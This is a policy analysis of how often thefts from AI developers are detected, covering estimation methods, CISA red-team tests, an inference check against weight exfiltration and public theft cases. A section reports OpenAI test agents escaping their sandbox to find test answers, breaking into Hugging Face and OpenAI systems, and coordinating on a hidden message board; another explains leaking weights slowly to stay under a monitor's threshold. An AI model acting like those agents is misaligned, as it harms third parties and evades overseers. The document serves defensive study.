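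Most of the Swiss cases involved fraud, so the result does not contradict the Dutch one, but the method has weaknesses. Bellert and colleagues list the Covid lockdown among the factors that could affect crime without affecting how often it is noticed or reported, but sending staff home may have affected that too. The method also combines noticing and reporting into one event, so even a perfect estimate would not give d.

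### Reports that have not arrived yet

Insurers have a related problem, which is that incidents from recent years are still coming to light. The hotel company Marriott suffered a major breach in 2014 that became public only in 2018. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, correct for such delays by dividing the number of incidents reported so far by the share of reports that should have arrived by now:

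corrected count = reported count / R(a),

where a is the time since the incidents happened and R(a) is the share of reports that arrive within that time. If companies have so far reported 30 incidents from a year ago, and 60 per cent of reports usually arrive within a year, the corrected count is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Another 20 reports should still be on their way.

Recent incidents can bias estimates of R(a) by making delays look short, because an incident that happened last month can be in the data only if someone reported it within a month. To deal with this, Sangari and Dallal start from the oldest incidents, whose late reports have had time to arrive, and work towards the newest. They also re-estimate the delays for each two-year period, because delays change. The average of the shorter delays rose from less than 60 days before early 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018. Avanzi and colleagues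 find that ignoring such changes can lead to underestimating how many breaches are still to be reported.

Sangari and Dallal compared their corrections with the counts a year later. The corrections made at the end of 2017 were too low for recent months, and those made at the end of 2018 were mostly too high.

The method cannot count incidents that are never reported. R(a) is a share of the reports that will eventually arrive, so it reaches 100 per cent by definition. Suppose another 200 incidents happened in the same year as the 50 in the example and will never be reported. The 30 reports and the record of past delays would be the same, so the corrected count would be too. To get from 50 to the true total of 250, an analyst would have to divide by d × r, which the method was supposed to supply.

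### Why secret theft is harder to count

Capture-recapture needs at least two lists and their overlap, which the security firms' annual reports do not provide. Mandiant's shares only distinguish intrusions that victims detected themselves from those they first heard about from an outsider or the attacker. Each case belongs to one category, so the overlap is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem, because once an agency has warned a company about an intruder, nobody can learn whether the company would have found the intruder itself.

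Pooling the case files of several organisations would create the opposite error. An agency might warn a company, which then hires a security firm and informs the police. The same discovery would appear in all three organisations' files, and an analyst who treated the files as independent would conclude that hardly any intrusions go undetected.

The numbers would also be small if the analysis covered only AI developers. Suppose one government knew of five thefts of AI technology and another knew of four. The formula would estimate a total of ten thefts if both governments knew of two of the same thefts, and twenty if they had only one in common. If they had none in common, it would give no estimate.

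The most serious difficulty is that some thefts, such as those of memorised training methods, may have no chance of appearing on any list. Like the 100 perfectly hidden intrusions in the earlier example, such thefts don't affect the estimate, however many there are. Any value of d calculated from lists of discovered thefts is therefore likely to be too high.

Economists face the same problem with cartels, whose members also hide what they do. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used firms that the European Commission had caught more than once between 1985 and 2005. If the authorities catch a firm in the first and third years but not the second, the second year counts as a miss, because the firm was still there to be caught. From such histories, Ormosi estimated that the authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. He treats the figure as an upper limit, because it comes from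 firms that were caught at least once, and others may hide too well ever to be caught.

Investigators could try this with hacking groups, since they often encounter the same ones again. They would be estimating the chance of detecting a group in a given year, which can be much higher than the chance of discovering any one theft. If a group carries out 20 thefts a year and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, even though victims would on average remain unaware of 19 of the 20.

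### Data that would permit an estimate

A usable estimate would start with case files from several organisations that cover the same companies over the same period and identify each intrusion in the same way. The files would have to record who told whom about each intrusion, so that analysts could remove referrals. After an outside warning, investigators could also check whether the victim's own tools had already raised an alarm that someone would have followed up. This check would partly substitute for the independent discovery that the warning prevented.

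Geer describes another method, which needs no overlap. Suppose a hunter catches and keeps 78 frogs, then catches 57 in a second hunt with the same effort. Removing 78 frogs reduced the catch by 21, so each hunt catches 21 / 78, or about 27 per cent, of the frogs present, and the pond originally held about 290. Investigators could search the same group of networks twice in quick succession, removing the intruders they find each time. The estimate would cover only intruders that this kind of search can find.

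The best addition would be a source that does not depend on traces in the victims' networks. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro 2026) shows how much this can matter. It used capture-recapture to estimate the number of actions AI agents took in a system where the true number was known. Two logs lost records in the same outages, while a third source showed what the agents had changed by the end of each run. With all three sources, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that passed the experiment's integrity checks, compared with 10 of those runs when only the two logs were used.

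Even the third source helps only if it is as likely to show actions missing from the logs as actions the logs recorded. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third source could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time but was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning.

For espionage, the independent source would have to be the thief's own records, obtained for example from a defector or a captured server. If such records listed 20 thefts and the victims had noticed six of them, the victims' detection rate would be an estimated 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 54. This assumes that the 20 thefts were typical. Thieves careless enough to expose their own records may also be careless in their victims' networks, in which case 30 per cent would be too high.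 Governments that hold such records rarely publish them, so most public evidence on how often defenders miss an intruder comes from staged attacks, whose number is known.

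## Controlled tests: how often defenders notice a simulated attack

The testers in a staged attack, known as a red team, know about every intrusion because they carried it out. They can therefore calculate the share that defenders notice without estimating how many went undetected. Some of the most detailed public results come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose red team breaks into real organisations and later publishes some of what happened.

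### Five tests by one agency

Four CISA advisories describe five tests, four of which the tested organisation had requested. A few of its staff, known as trusted agents, typically know about the test and can step in if it threatens to cause harm.

| Target | How CISA ran the test | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, 2022 | By request | Nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response |
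| Federal agency, 2023 | Without notice; five months in hiding, then three of joint work | Scattered signs that never led to a full investigation |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | By request, over about three months | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after CISA had reported a flaw; little on Windows machines |
| Government organisation, published 2026 | By request | Alerts that staff ignored or dismissed |
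| Water organisation, published 2026 | By request | The first break-ins, within 20 minutes |

The 2023 test most resembles a state-backed theft, because the red team imitated a foreign government's hackers and tried to stay hidden. CISA reported in July 2024 that the team took control of the agency's entire Windows network and moved from there into a partner organisation. After five months, the team revealed itself to the agency's security monitoring staff, who did not appear to be investigating any of its activity.

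Some people and tools at the agency had detected traces of the attack. Security software quarantined several of the team's programs, but staff did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on some servers without the security centre knowing. For a no-theft pledge, this still counts as a miss, because a government cannot act on a suspicion that never leaves one department.

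The testers also made detection easier than a spy would. They left the system logs intact and, after reaching their objectives, switched to a wider and often cruder set of tools to attract attention. Even so, the agency could reconstruct the full extent of the intrusion only by combining records from every available source, and it kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days.

During the test, a bug in one of the team's programs sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as abnormal. If the afternoon lasted six hours, the traffic averaged about 3 megabits per second. At that rate, stealing two terabytes of model weights would take about two months.

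CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in 2024, describes a test in which the red team got in through a tool that an earlier security exercise had left on a web server. The defenders started searching only after CISA told the organisation about this weakness. They declared an incident a week later and over several weeks removed most of the team's access, leaving it with only four machines. The organisation's security software had raised an alert about an earlier phishing attempt, but nobody had read it.

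This organisation evidently had staff who could find an intruder once they had a reason to look. Whether the test counts as a successful detection depends on how the warning is treated, because without it the defenders might have found the team later or not at all.

CISA used comparable methods in the two tests published in August 2026, which it ran at the same time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water organisation's staff quarantined three compromised workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government organisation's staff did not respond to the low- and medium-severity alerts they received, which arrived among thousands of false alarms. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) adds that they eventually reviewed some of the alerts the red team had caused, but marked them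 as false because they could not work out who owned the system concerned.

After the water organisation's staff blocked the first break-ins, its trusted agents gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. Starting from inside, the team took control of the domain and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before defenders caught it on a machine that restricted access to the industrial controls. An employee who steals from an AI developer also starts inside, so a company's speed at catching phishing may be a poor guide to its chance of catching an insider.

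### How far five tests can go

Defenders noticed the intruder without outside help in one of the five tests. If the five were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate would be from less than 1 to about 72 per cent. Counting the 2024 case as a success would raise the result to two in five and the interval to between 5 and 85 per cent. Both intervals are too wide to show much about how good defenders are.

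The sample isn't random either. An organisation that asks for a test may care more about security than most, or may have reason to worry. CISA publishes few of its results, and may favour dramatic failures because they teach other defenders more than uneventful successes do. However, CISA draws on its wider experience in the 2024 advisory when it says it is rare to find defenders who can quickly and effectively secure and monitor Active Directory, the system that controls accounts on most Windows networks. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the poor results, although CISA gives no rate.

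Better-prepared targets, however, were not always better at noticing attacks. CISA (2023) described the infrastructure operator it tested in 2022 as having a mature security posture, but the operator's defenders noticed nothing.

Tests also last a limited time, so the share of testers that defenders notice in a test of length T estimates d × F(T), the share of all intruders discovered within that time. Suppose defenders notice 20 per cent of testers in four-month tests. Mandiant's median for known spies is 122 days, so F(T) is about one half, and the detected share d would be 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 per cent.

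That correction is probably too generous to the defenders. Mandiant's median includes spies whom outsiders exposed, but no outsider warns the victim of a red team unless the testers arrange it. A test therefore mainly measures internal detection and cannot show how many thefts a company would learn about from an intelligence agency or a security firm.

The rules of a test can bias its result in either direction. Testers have less time than a state. The 2022 team had a workable plan for reaching a second sensitive system but ran out of time (CISA, 2023). Testers also report dangerous flaws as they find them, which alerts the target. But they get help that a thief would not, such as a list of the network ranges that hold sensitive systems. Defenders who know about a test may watch more closely than usual, or may dismiss real warning signs as part of the exercise.

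### Noticing an action and noticing a theft

After the covert part of the 2024 test, the red team staged 13 events to provoke a response, and CISA reports the reactions under 12 headings. The defenders presumably knew about the test by then, because the red team and the trusted agents had decided that the defenders should stop removing the team's access and only report what they saw.

- Staff reacted to four: a survey of the network's accounts, a mock data theft, suspicious traffic from a workstation, and simulated ransomware.
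- Automatic controls alone dealt with four more, for instance by deleting a well-known malicious file.
- The organisation did not report noticing the other four when they first happened. They included a new account with full administrative rights, for which someone had switched off the alert.

In the mock theft, the most relevant part of the test, the team tried to send one gigabyte of dummy sensitive data to an outside machine. A web proxy, which relays traffic between the network and the internet, probably blocked the first attempt, but the second succeeded. Hours later, the organisation blocked the team's connection and removed its access to the compromised machine. In a real attack, the victim would have noticed the intruder and could have reported a theft, but only after losing the data.

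Results like these can't be converted directly into a detection rate for whole intrusions, because the chances of noticing each action were not independent. A single weakness, such as a queue of unread alerts, can hide everything an intruder does. If staff noticed one action in three and the chances were independent, ten actions would all escape attention less than 2 per cent of the time. Yet defenders in these tests missed entire campaigns of many more than ten actions.

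The same problem affects the much larger datasets from companies that sell attack-simulation software. The software runs staged actions automatically, and the vendor can count how many its customers' tools blocked or flagged. These data can show that a customer's tools are badly configured, but they come from the vendor and cover only its own customers. Even millions of simulated actions would not show what share of intruders a company's staff would recognise.

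### Checking what a model sends out

Besides using general security tools to look for intruders, a developer can watch for the weights leaving, including through the answers a model sends to customers, which is the one channel the developer cannot close. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who controls a machine that serves a model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. It proposes checking whether the model would really have given those answers.

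A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed. Another machine using the same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer, apart from occasional differences caused by hardware and rounding.

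1. The serving machine answers the customer.
2. A separate verification server runs the true model over the same prompt and answer, with the same seed.
3. For each token, the server estimates how likely an honest machine would have been to choose it, given the usual small differences between machines.
4. If the answer departs too far from what an honest machine would produce, the server raises an alarm.

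The verifier already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one at a time. This typically makes the model run three to ten times faster, which reduces the computing time needed for checking.

A thief can still hide some data in the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, because an honest machine might produce either. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data could be hidden this way on four openly available models. For the largest, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), the check limited a thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the information that could otherwise have leaked.

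In the paper's example, a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the service sends out about a terabyte of answers a day. A thief could in principle get the weights out in about a day without the check. The check would limit the thief to hiding at most about 5 gigabytes a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

The protection is weaker for small models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 30-billion-parameter model take up about 60 gigabytes, so an attacker copying 5 gigabytes a day would have all of them in 12 days.

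False alarms could decide whether such a system works in practice. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. In a check of a million honest items, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. CISA's 2026 test of a government organisation shows what can happen to a genuine alert among thousands of false ones. An alarm may also come from a software fault rather than a theft, since the check detects any departure from the model's normal behaviour. Rinberg and colleagues count this as a benefit because it helps engineers find bugs.

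### What the check takes on trust

The guarantee depends on the verification server being uncompromised. Rinberg and colleagues put it on isolated hardware and software, so that an intruder who controls the serving machines does not automatically control the verification server as well. The verification server also needs a true copy of the model and reliable information about the prompt and the seed, because the comparison would be meaningless if the thief could tamper with them.

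The check covers only the model's answers, so the developer would need other defences against a thief who takes a backup or breaks into the systems where engineers develop the model. The check also doesn't help if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the verifier would reproduce that behaviour and find nothing wrong.

Within those limits, the thief can leak quickly and risk an alarm, or leak slowly enough to stay below the threshold. A careful thief will leak slowly, and the check will never detect the theft. But by the end of the 200 days, a newer model may have made the stolen one much less valuable.

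The delay also gives other methods of detection more time. If d for spies is 40 per cent, Mandiant's dwell times imply at least a one-in-five chance of discovering the thief within 200 days, compared with almost none within one day. This assumes that the thief must keep access throughout and is as easy to find as other spies. A developer that combined the check with good intrusion detection would gain more than separate tests of the two suggest.

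### Why limits on outgoing data do little for secrets

A simpler measure is to limit how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights, and to raise an alarm when the flow exceeds the limit. The least time a thief needs to stay unnoticed is

time = size of the stolen data / rate that escapes notice.

For weights, a strict limit can make this time very long. It barely matters for a document that describes a training method.

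| Data that can leave unnoticed | One terabyte of weights | A one-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 17 seconds |
| 5 megabytes a day | about 550 years | about 5 hours |

Making the limit a thousand times stricter would make stealing the weights impractical, but it would delay theft of the document only until the evening. A developer could hardly impose the stricter limit on most documents anyway, because they are on office networks, where staff have to send each other files all day. Someone could also steal a method by remembering it, which no network limit can prevent.

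Such a limit works only if someone enforces it. The 8 gigabytes that left the federal agency in one afternoon exceeded the daily allowance in the first row of the table, but no alarm went off. Automatically blocking traffic over the limit would have protected the agency better than an alert, but a government would not learn of the attempted theft unless someone investigated the block.

### A test that an AI developer could publish

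A government considering a no-theft pledge would want to know how often AI developers notice attempted thefts. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, measured how well a detector performs on open models, but did not test whether a developer's staff would notice a thief and recognise what was happening.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should do first. Standards for top-tier red-teaming of AI systems and their surrounding infrastructure ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing to leading AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market. The ranking still suggests that developers lack a common method. Without one, two companies could each report that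 they had "passed a red-team exercise" after tests of very different difficulty.

A useful publication would start with the number of attempts, including those that went badly for the developer. It would list what the testers tried to take, whether they began outside the company or with an employee's account, how long they had, and which defenders knew about the test. It would have to separate results for weights, code and documents, since a company could do well at detecting attempts to take weights and miss almost all the others.

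For each attempt, readers would need to know when the testers got in, when the first alert appeared, when a person acted on it, when the dummy data left, and when someone recognised the theft. The federal agency's administrators saw signs of the red team long before its security centre knew anything, so a single "time to detection" could make the same test look like a success or a failure, depending on which moment it measured. The developer should also say whether it could reconstruct what had been taken, because otherwise it could not show its government that a theft had occurred.

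The number of attempts also matters. If a developer caught ten out of ten simulated attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would still reach down to 69 per cent. It would have to catch about 35 out of 35 to raise the lower end to 90 per cent. The attempts would also have to use different methods, since repeating one method mostly shows how well the company detects that method.

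Developers may have good reasons to keep such results private. Details of what the defenders missed would help a thief, and a rival government that saw a low detection rate would learn that it could break a pledge with little risk. A developer could publish only the totals and give the rest to its own government in confidence. But companies with good results have more reason to publish than companies with bad ones, so an average of the published rates would probably be too high. A government could avoid this by requiring every major developer to take the same test and report the result to it.

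## What is known of thefts from AI developers, and how each came to light

Until developers publish such results, the direct evidence about AI companies is limited to thefts that have become public. Only a few have, and accounts of them often leave out who noticed the theft or how long it had gone on.

### The intrusion that OpenAI did not report

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times, whose article also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The article does not explain who noticed the intrusion or how.

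OpenAI's executives told the staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so did not consider the theft a threat to national security. The company did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public learned of the theft in July 2024, more than fourteen months after the staff did. Morris (2024) noted in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that OpenAI had never disclosed it.

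The executives may have been right about the hacker, but an intelligence agency might have recognised an internet address or an alias that OpenAI did not. Because the company kept the matter to itself, no government could check its finding of "no known ties".

The stolen material was also of a kind that a rival state would want. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, counts the breach as a theft of algorithmic secrets. Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and was on OpenAI's board in 2023.

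The theft became public because people inside the company talked. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI manager, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He said the dismissal was politically motivated, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. He alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times published its story. A government that relied on the company's own reports would not have learned of the theft, though it might have heard about it from an unhappy employee.

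### Google caught the same engineer twice

According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised the number to more than 1,000 in the expanded charges of February 2025. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. Ding had permission to read them for his job.

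Google had better defences against insiders than most companies. It monitored certain data transfers, logged uploads, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Copying the contents of source files, instead of transferring the files themselves, helped Ding avoid immediate detection. In late 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work in the United States.

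The discovery took place over a few weeks:

- On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account, and Google noticed.
- On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything.
- On 26 December he resigned.
- On about 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. Google then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.
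- On 6 January 2024 the FBI carried out a search warrant. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for the next day.

Google's dwell time in this case is at most six days if measured from the December upload to the interview, or 587 days if measured from the first upload to its discovery. Google's tools caught the small theft quickly but missed the large one, which Google found only after hearing about the investor event. The indictment does not identify who told Google about that event. If it was an outsider, the case could reasonably count as either internal detection or external notification in a yearly survey.

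Google could reconstruct the early uploads because it still had records from 2022. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, which Mandiant describes as common, they would have reached back only to the end of September 2023, almost five months after those uploads stopped. Google would then have known about the December files and perhaps nothing else. Ding also made the investigation easier by storing the stolen files in a Google account, where the FBI could get them with a warrant.

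The indictment made the case public in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that Ding stole more than two thousand pages and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. It also cites evidence that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

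Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the trial judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence was insufficient to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

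The acquittal is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prove that a state broke a no-theft pledge. Prosecutors had the stolen files, Ding's pitches to investors and an eleven-day trial, and they still could not link the theft to a state to the court's satisfaction. But under American espionage law, the question is what the thief intended or knew, whereas a no-theft pledge concerns what the state did. A thief may hope to please a government that has never heard of him, or may work only for money while officials secretly help. Neither an acquittal nor a conviction could therefore show whether the Chinese government had broken such a pledge.

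Governments can also act on less proof than a criminal court requires. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network while he appeals.

### Four terabytes from a supplier

Developers also share valuable material with other companies. In April 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies, and took four terabytes. Toner told the senators that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. Her testimony does not cover who discovered the breach.

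The amount is similar to the size of a leading model's weights. Thieves can evidently get that much data out of a company in the AI industry, but they may not be able to do the same at a developer, which can restrict traffic from the few machines that hold its weights more tightly than a data supplier can restrict its everyday traffic.

### A break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were looking for the answers to their test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to passwords and some internal data.

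Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and did so quickly. In a reconstruction of the attack, it dates the activity it could recover to 9–13 July and estimates that the intrusion into its own systems lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. The company's monitoring uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, and several warnings taken together revealed the break-in.

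Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in an internal OpenAI investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attacker. It confirmed this publicly the next day, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion before the two teams made contact.

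Hugging Face identified the source of the attack about a week after detecting it, but only because the source, OpenAI, got in touch. A spy would not ask the victim to cancel stolen passwords. Without OpenAI's call, Hugging Face would have had good records of the intrusion but only an educated guess about who was behind it.

The guess could have caused trouble if the agents had escaped from a laboratory in a rival country that had signed a no-theft pledge. The victim's government would have seen a sophisticated attack from that country's AI industry, in which code was stolen, and might have accused the state of a theft that no human had ordered. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during testing, so a pledge would need some way to deal with accidents.

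### What OpenAI missed in its own network

The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where detection went much less well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios's summary of the accompanying technical report describe the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server |
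| Late May | A team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to the message board and let the test continue |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after the server fails, and repairs it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to a full investigation |

OpenAI started the investigation that uncovered the activity 68 days after the first message and 22 days after the June alert. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent using it weeks earlier. The federal agency in CISA's 2023 test had the same weakness.

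This is the most detailed public record of how a leading developer responded to intruders in its own network, and it reflects poorly on the developer. Still, it may be a limited guide to how a developer would respond to spies. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, in an environment where staff expected strange behaviour. The same activity near OpenAI's model weights might have alarmed people sooner. But a spy would try to be less conspicuous than the agents, which crashed a server.

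### Distillation: millions of queries, no start date

In its February 2026 disclosure of unauthorised distillation, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The three companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A provider can therefore catch individual accounts every day without knowing that they belong to one campaign.

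Anthropic does not say when each campaign started or when it first recognised each one, so the time each went undetected is unknown. MiniMax's campaign is the only one Anthropic describes catching while still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. The other two may have ended before Anthropic understood what they were.

According to MeriTalk, the joint American advisory of September 2026 dates the activity to "at least late 2024" and describes billions of tokens extracted over millions of interactions. More than a year passed between the earliest known activity and Anthropic's announcement. The developers may have noticed sooner, since the date covers several companies' models and a developer may study a campaign for months before publishing anything.

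Toner notes that OpenAI and Google had also published information about distillation by Chinese firms. Governments took up the matter after the companies did. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers the accusation the White House made in April, and the advisory followed in September. The victims' own logs were a major source of what the public knows about this kind of copying.

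*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry responded to the accusation by telling the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". The Commerce Ministry also called the claims groundless. It defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

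The second argument is partly right. Toner agrees that distillation is not inherently wrong and describes the Chinese firms' conduct as a breach of contract. But the American complaint is mainly about how the firms got access, allegedly through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the ministry's point about common practice does not address that. The comparison is even weaker if the American companies distilled Chinese models that anyone may download and build on.

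Chen and Li also complain that the advisory provided no evidence. According to CyberScoop, the agencies say distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' strategy. Toner testified five months earlier that public information did not show how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. The agencies may know more than they can publish, but other countries would find it hard to judge a dispute over a pledge if the evidence stayed secret.

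### What the known cases can support

| Case | Taken | Began | First noticed | Authorities learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Details of AI designs | Early 2023 | By April 2023; unclear by whom | Company did not report it | July 2024 |
| Ding at Google | Over 1,000 files on chips and software | May 2022 | By Google: a late upload in early December 2023, the rest on about 29 December | By 6 January 2024 | March 2024 |
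| Mercor | Four terabytes, including training data | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | April 2026 |
| Hugging Face | Code, passwords, internal data | July 2026 | By Hugging Face, within days | By 16 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| Distillation of Claude | Over 16 million exchanges | Unclear | By Anthropic; date unclear | By February 2026 | February 2026 |

These cases show that a leading developer can discover a theft of its methods and tell no government. They also show that a company with good monitoring and long logs can miss an insider for nineteen months, and that a smaller company can catch an AI-driven intruder within days.

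These cases cannot show how often any of this happens. Of the three break-ins other than Mercor, the authorities learned of two soon after the victims understood them. If those three were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that reaches the authorities would run from 9 to 99 per cent. The sample also favours reported thefts, because criminal charges are public and companies can keep unreported thefts secret. The OpenAI theft is known only because people talked about it.

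None of the four cases is an established theft by a state. OpenAI blamed a private individual, the judge found no proof that Ding knowingly served China, Toner does not identify Mercor's hackers, and nobody directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The record would look like this if states rarely stole from AI developers, or if they stole often and went undetected. Ding pitched his company in public and left the files on his employer's servers, which a professional would not have done.

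### Why no theft of weights is on the list

Toner's examples of trade secrets already stolen from top firms are algorithmic secrets, chip designs and training data. They include no model weights, and neither do the other cases here. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. Call that chance p. If n thefts of weights had taken place, each with the same independent chance, then

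chance that none is public = (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that a theft becomes public, p | After 1 theft | After 5 thefts | After 10 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% |

If developers noticed 40 per cent of weight thefts and half of those became public, each theft would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be about one in three for five thefts and less than 5 per cent for fourteen. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence against widespread theft of weights, but almost no evidence against one or two thefts.

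Recent thefts have also had less time to come to light. The OpenAI forum theft became public more than a year after it happened, so a theft of weights in the summer of 2026 could easily still be secret.

The distillation campaigns provide some indirect evidence about weight theft. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that already had the new model's weights would have had little reason to query it through fraudulent accounts, so MiniMax probably did not have them at that point. But an intelligence service could have had the weights and kept them from commercial laboratories, since sharing them would increase the risk of exposure.

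### Are AI developers better placed than the average victim?

RAND's 2024 study of model weights provides a scale for comparing developers' defences with the people who might attack them. It defines five security levels by the attacker that a system could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals looking for an easy target;
3. criminal organisations and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable states;
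5. those states' highest-priority operations.

An average company mostly faces attackers from the first three levels, and these attackers account for most of the cases behind the published averages. A developer whose government is considering a no-theft pledge has to worry about attackers from the fourth and fifth levels. According to Toner's summary, RAND found many improvements that AI companies could make immediately, but thought that resisting more sophisticated attacks would need large investments over a longer period.

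The levels measure how hard a theft is to carry out, not how likely the developer is to notice it. Better security can even lower the share of thefts that are noticed. Suppose ten ordinary thieves and ten expert ones steal from a developer, which notices 60 per cent of the ordinary thieves and 20 per cent of the experts. It notices eight of the twenty thefts, or 40 per cent. If stronger defences then keep out nine of the ordinary thieves and two of the experts, nine thieves still get in, and the developer would on average notice about two of them, or 24 per cent. The developer is much safer, but its government would learn of a smaller share of the successful thefts. That smaller share would matter less if the developer also noticed failed attempts and could trace them.

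Developers do have advantages. Their most valuable files are few and very large, so they can concentrate their monitoring on a small number of machines. They can afford good investigators. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike after the July incident. They also get unusual attention from their governments. In the Ding case, the FBI carried out its search about eight days after Google found the early uploads, and few companies in other industries can expect three national agencies to issue a joint advisory after a theft. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, so each has a chance to recognise an actor that another has already encountered.

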